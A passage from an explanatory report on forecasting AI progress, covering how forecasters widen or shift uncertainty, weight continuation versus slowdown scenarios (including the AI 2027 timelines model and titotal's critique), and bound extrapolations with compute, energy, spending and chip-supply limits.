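In December 2025 the model, with Lifland's parameters, gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. The AI Futures Project reported that he moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. He had already moved the forecast of the group's previous model for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked better. He made a smaller correction this time because the new model had been tested more. He also worried that a shortage of training data, which the model did not represent separately, might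 slow progress.

Both are reasons to expect later dates, so they justify shifting the whole distribution. Widening it would increase the distances from the center. How much Lifland shifted or widened his distribution depends on the scale. In calendar years, the gap between his median and 90th percentile grew from about 31 years to 53, which looks like a widening by a factor of 1.7. Measured as a wait from December 2025, however, the median rose from about 4.9 years to 6.5. Multiplying every waiting time by the same ratio would have moved the 90th percentile to about 2074 without any widening on the log scale. The further move to 2085 widens the upper half of the distribution by only about 10% on that scale, so most of the adjustment was a shift.

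Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He had a strong intuition that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, and some private information also suggested earlier dates. But he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's time horizons and wanted to err on the side of caution. If horizons grew at a constant exponential rate, with his other parameters unchanged, the milestone would come five years later, in 2034. When reasons for earlier and later dates roughly cancel at the median, they are a good reason to widen the distribution, because any of them could turn out to outweigh the others.

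In August 2026, Halstead both delayed and widened the model's forecast. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that he found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Fitting a log-normal waiting time to the model's two probabilities gives a median in mid-2028 and a log standard deviation of about 1.2. Fitting one to Halstead's gives a median around December 2028, close to the January 2029 he published, and a log standard deviation of about 1.5. By this estimate, he delayed the median by about six months and widened the spread by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, depending on how close "nearly 90%" is to 90%.

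His considerations fit that mixture. Two favored an earlier date. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgment on tasks with checkable answers, and he expected higher spending on AI infrastructure. But he also thought that weak reasoning or poor alignment might hold back coding automation, and that unknown problems should move the median later.

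In August, Kokotajlo instead made his distribution slightly narrower than the model's. The model now had three methods of dating the Automated Coder, based on coding speedup, company revenue and time horizons, and all three gave him similar dates. The Particle Data Group would give weight to such agreement only to the extent that the measurements were independent. Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three methods himself, and Lifland and colleagues concede that their existing views may have subconsciously influenced such choices.

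The resulting forecasts differ far more in width than in their early dates, as Lifland and colleagues show.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Some of that difference comes from the parameters each forecaster gave the model and some from the later adjustments, both of which are largely judgment.

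### How widening goes wrong

Widening an interval does not correct a biased center. Suppose a forecaster expects a halving time of 16 months and the true value is 8.4. With a log standard deviation of 0.295, the true value is 2.2 standard deviations away, just outside the 95% interval. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.5 brings it inside, but the forecaster's median still implies that the compute requirement will fall by a factor of 13 in five years, when it will fall by a factor of 140. If a doubt has a direction, as Lifland's did, the forecaster should shift the center, because symmetric widening would put half of the added probability on the wrong side.

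A large factor also produces absurd extremes. With the factor from energy projections, the lower end of the interval is a halving time of 0.8 months, at which the compute requirement falls about 50,000-fold in a year. Such draws can dominate the results of a simulation. If the halving time is log-normal, the average gain from algorithms over any fixed period is infinite, because as halving times get shorter, the gain grows faster than their probability falls. The average is infinite even without widening, but a simulation rarely draws a value extreme enough to reveal this when the distribution is narrow. Medians and other percentiles remain finite. Shlyakhter recommends cutting off inflated tails where outside evidence rules them out, though he notes that the evidence often sets no sharp limit.

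Widening a growth rate's interval symmetrically also moves the latest dates in a forecast more than the earliest ones. Suppose a milestone requires ten halvings of the compute requirement. At 8.4 months each, that takes seven years. The fitted spread gives a 95% interval of 3.9 to 12.5 years, and widening the spread by a factor of 1.5 extends the interval to 2.9 to 16.7 years. The early end moves by one year and the late end by more than four. The median stays at seven years, but the average wait grows by about five months. A forecaster who widens an input this way will therefore report a later average date, even without meaning to predict a delay.

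Widening both the inputs and the output to reflect the same doubt overstates the uncertainty. Suppose a waiting time with a median of five years is the product of three independent inputs, each with a log standard deviation of 0.3. Its 95% interval is 1.8 to 14 years. Multiplying each input's log standard deviation by 1.5 widens the interval to 1.1 to 23 years. If the forecaster then multiplies the output's log standard deviation by 1.5 as well, because of the same doubt about the input data, the interval becomes six months to 49 years.

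Kokotajlo's December adjustment may contain some of this overlap. His worries included whether time horizons would grow exponentially or faster, and what horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model already had parameters for both, so varying them in the simulations would put some of that doubt into the output before he adjusted it. Halstead looked for this problem in August and observed that the trend in coding speedup should already reflect weak reasoning and poor alignment. The trend would overstate future progress only if reasoning and alignment improved more slowly than technical skill.

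### Why forecasters widen anyway

The usual defence of widening an interval by judgment is that there is no better way to allow for unknown errors. A forecaster can model a known source of doubt by adding an equation or a separate scenario, but cannot model a mistake that nobody has noticed. Leaving the interval alone is hard to defend, because stated errors were too small in every dataset that Shlyakhter analyzed. The Particle Data Group's compilers openly describe their scale factor as an attempt to address ignorance by increasing the error.

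The difference can matter for decisions. When Shlyakhter applied his physics value of u to a published projection of sea-level rise, the chance of a rise above 150 cm by 2050 went from about five in a million to 1.8%. He argued that policy should use the 1.8% figure, even though there was no record of errors in sea-level projections and he had to borrow one from physics.

Shlyakhter accepts that a borrowed factor ignores the quality of the study at hand, and recommends that analysts first calculate the uncertainty by a standard method, then apply the factor as a separate, clearly stated step that anyone can reverse. The December and August adjustments only partly follow this advice. The AI Futures Project publishes each forecaster's model output beside the adjusted forecast, so a reader can undo the whole change. But a reader who accepts Lifland's worry about training data and rejects his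 allowance for unknown mistakes cannot tell how much of the move to 2032 to keep.

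## Weights on continuation, slowdown and acceleration

A wide interval suits vague doubts about a fitted trend. But a forecaster may expect a specific event that would sharply change the growth rate from a particular date, such as AI companies running short of money around 2028 or AI starting to speed up its own development. A scenario mixture gives each such path its own probability. It works like a mixture over fitting windows, except that its components are possible futures instead of periods of past data.

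### Drawing the path first

Each simulation run picks a path first, then draws that path's parameters, such as the doubling time and the date of any slowdown. The order matters because one event often affects several inputs. If investors lose confidence, spending on chips and research staff will probably fall together. A model that draws the two growth rates independently will often pair a slump in one with a boom in the other, so it produces too few runs in which both slow.

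Suppose a milestone is ten doublings of the time horizon away. The continuation path has a weight of 70%, and its doubling time has a median of 4 months and a log standard deviation of 0.2. The slowdown path has a weight of 30%, and its doubling time has a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 0.3. The median wait is 3.3 years on the first path and 10 years on the second. The table compares this mixture with a single log-normal distribution that has the same mean and spread on the log scale.

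| | Two-path mixture | Single log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 3.7 years | 4.6 years |
| Mean wait | 5.5 years | 5.4 years |
| Chance of less than 2.5 years | 5% | 13% |
| Chance of 5 to 7 years | 5% | 22% |
| Chance of more than 10 years | 15% | 8% |

The two distributions have nearly the same mean but little else in common. The single distribution puts over a fifth of its probability on a wait of five to seven years, which is unlikely on either path. It also makes a very early date more likely, because a log-normal wide enough to cover the slowdown extends just as far toward early dates on a log scale.

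Readers can't always infer the weights of a mixture from its median. If the forecaster raises the weight on the slowdown from 10% to 30%, the median moves only from 3.4 to 3.7 years, although the chance of waiting more than ten years triples. An equal increase from 40% to 60% moves the median from 4.0 to 7.5 years. The difference between two forecasters' medians can therefore greatly overstate or understate how much their views differ.

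### How long trends last

One way to set the weight on continuation is to ask how long trends of a given age usually last. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb inspired by Lindy's Law, that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In its usual mathematical form, a trend that has run for t years lasts at least T more with probability

t / (t + T).

The formula assumes that we are equally likely to be observing the trend at any point in its total life. If a trend that is t years old will last at least T more years, it has completed at most t/(t + T) of its life. Under that assumption, the probability of this is also t/(t + T). METR's time-horizon series is roughly seven years old, so the formula gives a 70% chance that the trend will last at least three more years.

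The alternative is a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of a break every year however old the trend is. To compare the two rules, we can choose a hazard that also gives the trend an even chance of lasting seven more years. That hazard is about 9.4% a year, and the trend's chance of lasting three more years is then 0.5^(3/7), or about 74%.

| Further years | Lindy rule | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
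| 1 | 88% | 91% |
| 3 | 70% | 74% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 26% | 14% |
| 30 | 19% | 5% |

Under the Lindy rule, if a trend lasts three more years, its chance of lasting another three rises to 77%. Under a constant hazard, the chance stays at 74% because the trend's age doesn't affect its risk of breaking. A constant hazard suits breaks with outside causes, such as a war or a new training method. Kokotajlo considered a similar assumption for time horizons, with a fixed chance each year that a new paradigm changes the slope. The Lindy rule suits a forecaster who doesn't know whether the trend is fragile or robust, since each year it survives is evidence that it is robust.

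For forecasts of a few years, the choice between the rules hardly matters, and how the forecaster defines the trend matters more. The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 is about three years old, so under the Lindy rule it has only a 50% chance of lasting three more years. Neither formula accounts for a known deadline, such as the end of a funding plan. Neither predicts whether a break would be a slowdown or an acceleration, so the forecaster still has to divide the remaining probability between the two.

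### The weights in the AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI surpasses human programmers in early 2027 and soon afterward automates AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the modeling behind that date. It forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolates METR's time horizons at 80% reliability, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 with a median doubling time of 4.5 months.

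Lifland and Jurkovic each gave weights to three shapes of growth. On the exponential path, the doubling time stays constant. On the superexponential path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and on the subexponential path, 10% more. Lifland's weights were 45% exponential, 45% superexponential and 10% subexponential, and Jurkovic's were 50%, 40% and 10%.

The effect of the weights depends on how far away the target is. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of work, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimate was ten years of work, or about 16 doublings. The next table uses their median doubling time and leaves out their later adjustments, including the one for AI speeding up research.

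| Growth path | Ten doublings | Sixteen doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| Exponential | 3.8 years | 6.0 years |
| Subexponential | 6.0 years | 13.5 years |

Moving probability from the exponential to the superexponential path therefore brings Lifland's date forward about twice as much as Jurkovic's.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave so much weight to superexponential growth mainly because METR had early evidence of faster growth since 2024, and because, for people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. They admitted that the same might not be true of AI. The recent speedup affected both the weight on further acceleration and the starting rate, because they chose their doubling time of 4.5 months by weighing METR's faster and slower estimates.

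### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique of the model. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers the main points.

titotal argued that superexponential growth had received far too much weight, and that the recent speedup was probably a blip or a new, faster exponential. The chosen curve also has a strange property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, even infinitely many doublings take only

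4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028 whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. titotal also showed that very different curves fit the past data, and that the model matched the earlier data poorly when run backward from 2025.

The AI Futures Project accepted several of these points, including that the recent speedup was weak evidence and that its published reasoning had been underdeveloped. A coding error had caused much of the poor fit to past data and made the median about nine months too early. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller changes, moved this method's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

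But the group also concluded that it should have given superexponential growth a weight of more than 45%, mainly because of how time horizons are defined. A task's length is the time people need to complete it, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

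The group tested this with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times faster. In the time allowed for a task, they could make 100 attempts. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could recognize a success, they would complete the task about 87% of the time, so they would pass an 80% threshold even on tasks where most ordinary attempts fail.

The second argument is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. An AI that has these skills can apply them repeatedly, so going from 1,000-year projects to 2,000-year projects should require less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

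In reply to the point about the infinite horizon, the group said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because how easy the next doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a good defence of the general shape, but it also means that the original simulation was valid only near its actual starting point.

The argument from infinite horizons is stronger for the distant future than for the next few years. It shows that growth must eventually accelerate if AI is to surpass people at every task length, but the group acknowledges that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He also estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without knowing what his answers implied for the model. His comparison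 of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effective compute than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30% less.

The data since then don't settle which path is right. Twenty months after March 2025, the doubling time should be 2.5 months on the superexponential path, 4.5 on the exponential path and 6.5 on the subexponential one. Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. But in the model, AI can also speed up research on all three paths. A speedup of 1.25 would reduce the exponential path's doubling time to 3.6 months, and a speedup of 1.8 would do the same for the subexponential path. Progress could also accelerate earlier on some kinds of work than on others. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, predicts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software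 tasks whose results are easy to check.

The later AI Futures Model replaced the three weighted shapes with a continuous parameter, the factor by which each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier or harder. Its median is 0.92, so each doubling takes 8% less effective compute than the one before. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa writes that changing this parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to pin the parameter down.

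The size of the effect depends on the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's inputs from December 2025, assuming purely exponential growth delayed the milestone by only five years. The AI Futures Project reports that also assuming the recent doubling time of about four months brought the date back to 2030.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

The case for a slowdown usually starts with computing power, because spending on it can't keep multiplying forever. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons.

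Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so the rate of improvement depends on the compute available for experiments and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency soon settles into growing at a fixed multiple of that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute. Then

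horizon growth = e × (1 + r) × compute growth,

where e is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms, and r is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more compute for experiments. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so e must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

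Whitfill and colleagues checked e by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family uses nearly the same algorithms throughout, so differences between its members mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic scales, straight lines with a common slope fitted well, explaining 91% of the variation within groups, or 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more compute makes the horizon a little under three times longer. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and most horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

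The forecast combines a reconstruction of OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025 with the company's projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. It assumes that spending grows at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that computation per dollar improves at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward.

An AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given time, so more of its growth must happen after the slowdown begins. If the growth rate halves on a certain date, a milestone expected one year after that date comes one year late, and one expected four years after it comes four years late.

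Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a version in which extra compute helps less and less. This raises the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven, so they regard their main results as a lower limit on the delay if returns to compute are falling.

The model's biggest weakness is that it leaves research labor out of algorithmic progress. This rules out a future in which AI researchers keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, the team added human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and found that halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But they did not add AI labor, which METR now thinks caused much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

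Recent growth also fits the strict proportion badly. The doubling time of time horizons fell from seven months to 3.6, so their growth rate nearly doubled, while growth in training compute hardly changed over a similar period. Epoch AI put compute growth at four to five times a year in 2024, and its *Trends in AI* puts it at five times a year in November 2026. The comparison is rough because the study uses total research compute, not just training compute. Still, something other than the growth of training compute probably accelerated time horizons, and it could also soften the effect of a compute slowdown.

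The study's calendar dates are probably too late as well, since time horizons had already reached about a work week by November 2026, but its relative delays are still useful for building a slowdown path. A forecaster who gives equal weight to OpenAI's projection and the old compute trend would put half the probability near 2029 and half near 2033. Averaging the dates would give 2031, which neither path predicts.

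### Compute growth in Kwa's simpler model

Kwa's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not use time horizons. It assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, and that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032.

Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. It doubles in 2030, and its yearly growth factor then falls gradually to 1.25 by 2058. Over the five years from 2030, compute grows about 28-fold, compared with 119-fold at the earlier rate. Human research staff double each year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year.

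On the log scale, a drop in compute growth from 2.6-fold to twofold a year is a 27% slowdown. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, horizon growth would slow by the same 27%. In Kwa's model, effective compute grows 13-fold a year at the initial rates (2.6 times 5). Replacing 2.6 with 2 reduces that to tenfold, which is only 10% slower. The compute shortage would also slow gains in software efficiency, but automation adds research labor at the same time. The same compute slowdown therefore has a much smaller effect in Kwa's model, and a forecaster who gives it a 50% weight still has to decide which of these responses to expect.

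Both studies treat the slowdown in compute as certain, so each result describes a single scenario rather than a weighted average of several. Kwa also describes a worse case, in which growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies find no new way to improve performance by spending resources. METR's note forecasts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls in a similar way or someone deliberately slows it, but doesn't estimate the probability of such a stall. Using the 2032 median as a forecast therefore requires a separate estimate of that probability.

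### Named causes and base rates

A forecaster can set the weight on a slowdown by looking at specific causes or at how often trends break. Specific causes help to date the slowdown and estimate its size, and Whitfill and colleagues got both from OpenAI's spending plan. Causes also show which inputs would slow together. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can probably continue to 2030, and that a change in investor sentiment is among the most credible reasons it might not.

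Forecasters can easily give too much weight to a persuasive reason for expecting a trend to change. In December 2025, for example, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not because he expected a limit on scaling up reinforcement learning, but no slowdown had appeared eleven months later.

Forecasters are less tempted to exaggerate base rates, which also reflect causes that nobody has thought of. Their weakness is that they depend on which trends the forecaster chooses for comparison. The Lindy rule, for example, gives a seven-year-old trend a 30% chance of breaking within three years, whether the trend is AI spending or something that costs nothing to sustain.

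The two methods estimate the same risk, so the forecaster shouldn't treat their results as separate risks. Suppose the named causes are shortages of funding, chips and power, each with an independent 10% chance of slowing growth within three years. Together they give a 27% chance of a slowdown. Counting the Lindy rule's 30% as another independent risk would raise the total to 49%.

It seems better to let the base rate set the rough total weight on a break in the trend, and to use the named causes to divide that weight among possible dates and sizes. A cause should raise the total only if it makes the present trend more likely to break than the trends behind the base rate. A published spending plan that flattens in 2028 probably meets that test, but a general feeling that exponentials can't last does not, because the base rate already reflects it.

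Slowdown and acceleration can also happen together. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that growth in compute will slow near the end of the decade, but describes strongly superexponential growth in horizons as plausible by then. A mixture of one slow path and one fast path omits that combination. A better approach is to give separate weights to the growth of inputs and to what each unit of input achieves, then consider whether the two are correlated.

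### Slowdowns already in the data

A weight on slowdown can also count past slowdowns twice, because the fitted trend already includes them. Suppose a quantity doubled once a year in seven of the last ten years and grew at half that rate in the other three. Its average growth was 0.85 doublings a year. A forecaster who uses that average as the continuation path, and then adds a 30% chance of growth at half that average, expects only about 0.72 doublings a year. Over ten years, the difference compounds to a factor of 2.4. The forecaster should either use the average alone or give 70% to one doubling a year and 30% to half a doubling.

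The same mistake is harder to see when the slowdown is gradual. The growth rate measured from 2019 to 2025 already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find, yet many people expect AI progress to slow for that reason. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, this effect is part of the fixed ratio between algorithmic progress and compute growth. It would slow progress further only if research inputs stopped growing fast enough to offset it, or if the difficulty of finding ideas began to rise faster than before.

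The model may also already include a slowdown. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both reduce the growth of compute after the late 2020s, so adjusting their output for scarce chips would count that shortage twice. By contrast, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no wars or other catastrophes, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption to supply chains. A separate weight for those events would not double-count anything in the simulation, though it would partly overlap with a base rate that includes trends ended by such events.

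## Physical and economic limits as bounds on an extrapolation

A limit sets how large a quantity can become, unlike a slowdown, which changes how fast it grows. Transistors can't shrink below the size of an atom, and AI companies can't spend more than the world earns. An extrapolated distribution often puts some probability beyond such limits, and the forecaster has to decide what to do with it.

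### Four ways to apply a limit

Let X be the gain, in orders of magnitude, that a trend predicts over some period, and let L be the limit on that gain. The trend gives X a density f(x), and F(L) is the probability that X is at most L.

Truncation removes the probability above the limit and rescales the rest to total one:

new density = f(x) / F(L) for x up to L, and zero above it.

Censoring moves the same probability onto the limit itself:

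Y = min(X, L).

Y then equals L with probability 1 − F(L), and nothing below the limit changes.

A curve that levels off starts to slow before it reaches the limit. The usual choice is the S-shaped logistic curve, which in orders of magnitude is

Y = X − log₁₀(1 + 10^(X − L)).

Y is almost equal to X far below the limit. At the point where the trend would reach the limit, the curve gives half the maximum gain.

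These formulas treat L as known. If the limit is itself uncertain, the forecaster draws a new value of L in each run and then applies one of them. With censoring, and a limit independent of the trend,

P(Y > y) = P(X > y) × P(L > y).

Suppose the ten-year gain is normally distributed with a mean of 4 orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is 5. About 16% of the runs exceed the limit. In the last row of the table, the limit is also normally distributed, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

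| Treatment | Mean | Median | Chance of more than 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.00 | 4.00 | 31% |
| Truncation | 3.71 | 3.80 | 18% |
| Censoring | 3.92 | 4.00 | 31% |
| Levelling off | 3.84 | 3.96 | 25% |
| Uncertain limit, censored | 3.80 | 3.83 | 21% |

Truncation lowers the median because it removes the fast runs entirely, whereas censoring lets them grow at full speed until they reach the limit. The two methods give different forecasts well before any run reaches the limit. If growth is steady, a run that gains 5 orders of magnitude in ten years gains 2 in the first four. The 16% of runs that reach a milestone at 2 orders of magnitude within four years are therefore exactly the runs that truncation deletes. This leaves no chance of reaching the milestone that early, even though the fastest of those runs would take years to hit the ceiling.

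Truncation is right when values beyond the limit were never possible, such as a negative halving time. When the limit is a ceiling on how far a trend can go, it makes more sense to use censoring or let the trend level off. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to turn very fast growth into an S-curve long before it reaches any theoretical extreme, but they leave open whether the known bottlenecks would slow AI progress or halt it.

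Forecasters who use a curve that levels off need to choose its ceiling carefully. In the AI Futures Project's model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve whose ceiling is above 100%. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, the curve would never reach it, and humans would always remain better at some important coding task.

### Limits on chips

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses a physical limit to forecast the speed of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Epoch AI found that transistor size and the number of cores (units that work in parallel) explained almost all the progress in speed across 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It extrapolated both trends and stopped each one at a limit.

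The model represents the limit on transistor size as a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometers (billionths of a meter) and nearly all of its probability between 0.7 and 3. After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until the number of transistors per core also reaches a limit, which is uncertain too. In every simulated path, growth therefore slows at the first limit, with a median date of 2030, and stops at the second, with a median date of 2033. The predicted ceiling is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, reached between 2027 and 2035.

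This is censoring with uncertain limits. The forecast covers only 32-bit arithmetic outside the specialized units that modern chips use for AI, and it does not account for the possibility of stacking circuits in three dimensions. Epoch AI also converts the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over three years of use. But one chip would perform about that many operations in three years, so the conversion seems to leave out the chip's price. For a $10,000 chip, a forecaster who copied the figure would set the bound four orders of magnitude too high.

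Energy per operation gives a second bound. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient the standard type of chip can become, given the energy it uses to switch transistors and move data along wires. They gave each input a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, and drew values at random. For 16-bit arithmetic, the median limit was about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the median limit around 2038, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 2033 to 2043.

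A different technology could go further. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If each operation involves about ten erasures, this limit leaves room for another 6.5 orders of magnitude in energy efficiency, which would take 44 years at 40% a year. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might avoid this limit too. For software, Forethought estimates room for about 12 orders of magnitude (range 9 to 15), whereas Cotra capped algorithmic gains at between two and five. These estimates differ so much that a single fixed ceiling is hard to justify.

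An efficiency limit bounds total computation only when combined with an energy budget. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the energy the world uses in a year could power about 10³⁵ operations at their median estimate of the efficiency limit. Recent leading models take around 10²⁶ operations to train, and training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a single training run would require 10³⁵ operations in about 13 years.

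A tighter limit may apply to single training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between and within chips becomes a serious constraint beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a scale that training runs would reach in about three years at the current pace. Developers might raise this limit by processing much more data in parallel.

### Spending

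The limit on spending is closer than most physical limits. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026 and 60% more in 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI investment at approaching $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output.

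Earlier investment booms are the usual benchmark for AI investment. Ahamed (2026), who has written a history of the American railroad boom of the 1870s, puts that boom at 2–3% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that US investment in AI infrastructure will average 3.63% of GDP over 2025 to 2032, more than the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Columbia Business School reported an earlier estimate of his, 2.8%. In 2026, the investment of five large technology companies will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they increasingly depend on outside lenders and investors.

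The railroad boom's share of output is a historical high, but not necessarily a ceiling. The date at which spending reaches its limit isn't very sensitive to the limit's exact level. At 60% growth a year, AI investment would rise from 1% of world output to 3% in a little over two years and to 10% in about five, so an error of more than a factor of three in the ceiling would change the date by about two and a half years.

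A ceiling on yearly spending would slow the growth in computing power gradually rather than stop it at once. Suppose investment has been growing by 70% a year and chips have been getting 30% more cost-effective each year, so the stock of computing power has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. If investment then stays flat and no chips retire, the stock still grows 1.7-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second, and its annual growth keeps falling toward 1.3-fold. Growing lead times would also slow growth gradually, since Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project.

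Leading developers can also grow faster than the industry for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that once they have absorbed most of the rest, sustaining fourfold yearly growth would require total investment to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy.

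The limit on spending depends on the AI progress being forecast, because fast progress would raise output and therefore the amount companies could spend. In the worked example, the uncertain limit lowers the mean to 3.80 orders of magnitude when it is independent of the trend. If runs with fast trends tend to have high limits, with a correlation of 0.8, the mean is 3.98 and the limit has little effect.

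### Electric power and chip supply

Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. Forethought guesses that the share could rise to a ceiling of between 10% and 30%, or 20 to 60 times the 2025 level. How long this would take depends mostly on which growth rate the forecaster uses. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) reports that the power needs of data centers have been roughly doubling every year, and at that pace AI would reach the ceiling in four to six years. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that AI-focused data centers will triple their consumption by 2030. At that much slower rate, AI would reach the ceiling in 14 to 19 years.

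Forecasts of US data-center power have been rising quickly. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9–17% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% today. That range is 60% higher than EPRI's previous one. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that BloombergNEF nearly doubled its forecast of US data-center power, to 194 gigawatts.

For the next few years, power looks more likely to delay new computing capacity than to cap it. Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months more recently. But Ostrovsky points out that electricity is cheap compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford to generate power on site. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. A model could represent this by adding a random delay to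 new computing capacity without changing the eventual total.

Chip supply has several limits. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and over 90% of its advanced packaging, which joins that memory to processors. They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. If AI's use of these wafers doubles every year and total output stays the same, AI would need the entire supply by about 2028, leaving none for phones or laptops.

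The packaging limit shows how quickly such a bound can move. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package around 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 a year later. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites projections of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, with the shortfall narrowing from 20% to 10% over the year. On those projections, a ceiling fixed at the 2024 capacity would be too low by a factor of more than three within two years.

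| Limit | Room left | Assumed growth | Reached around |
|---|---|---|---|
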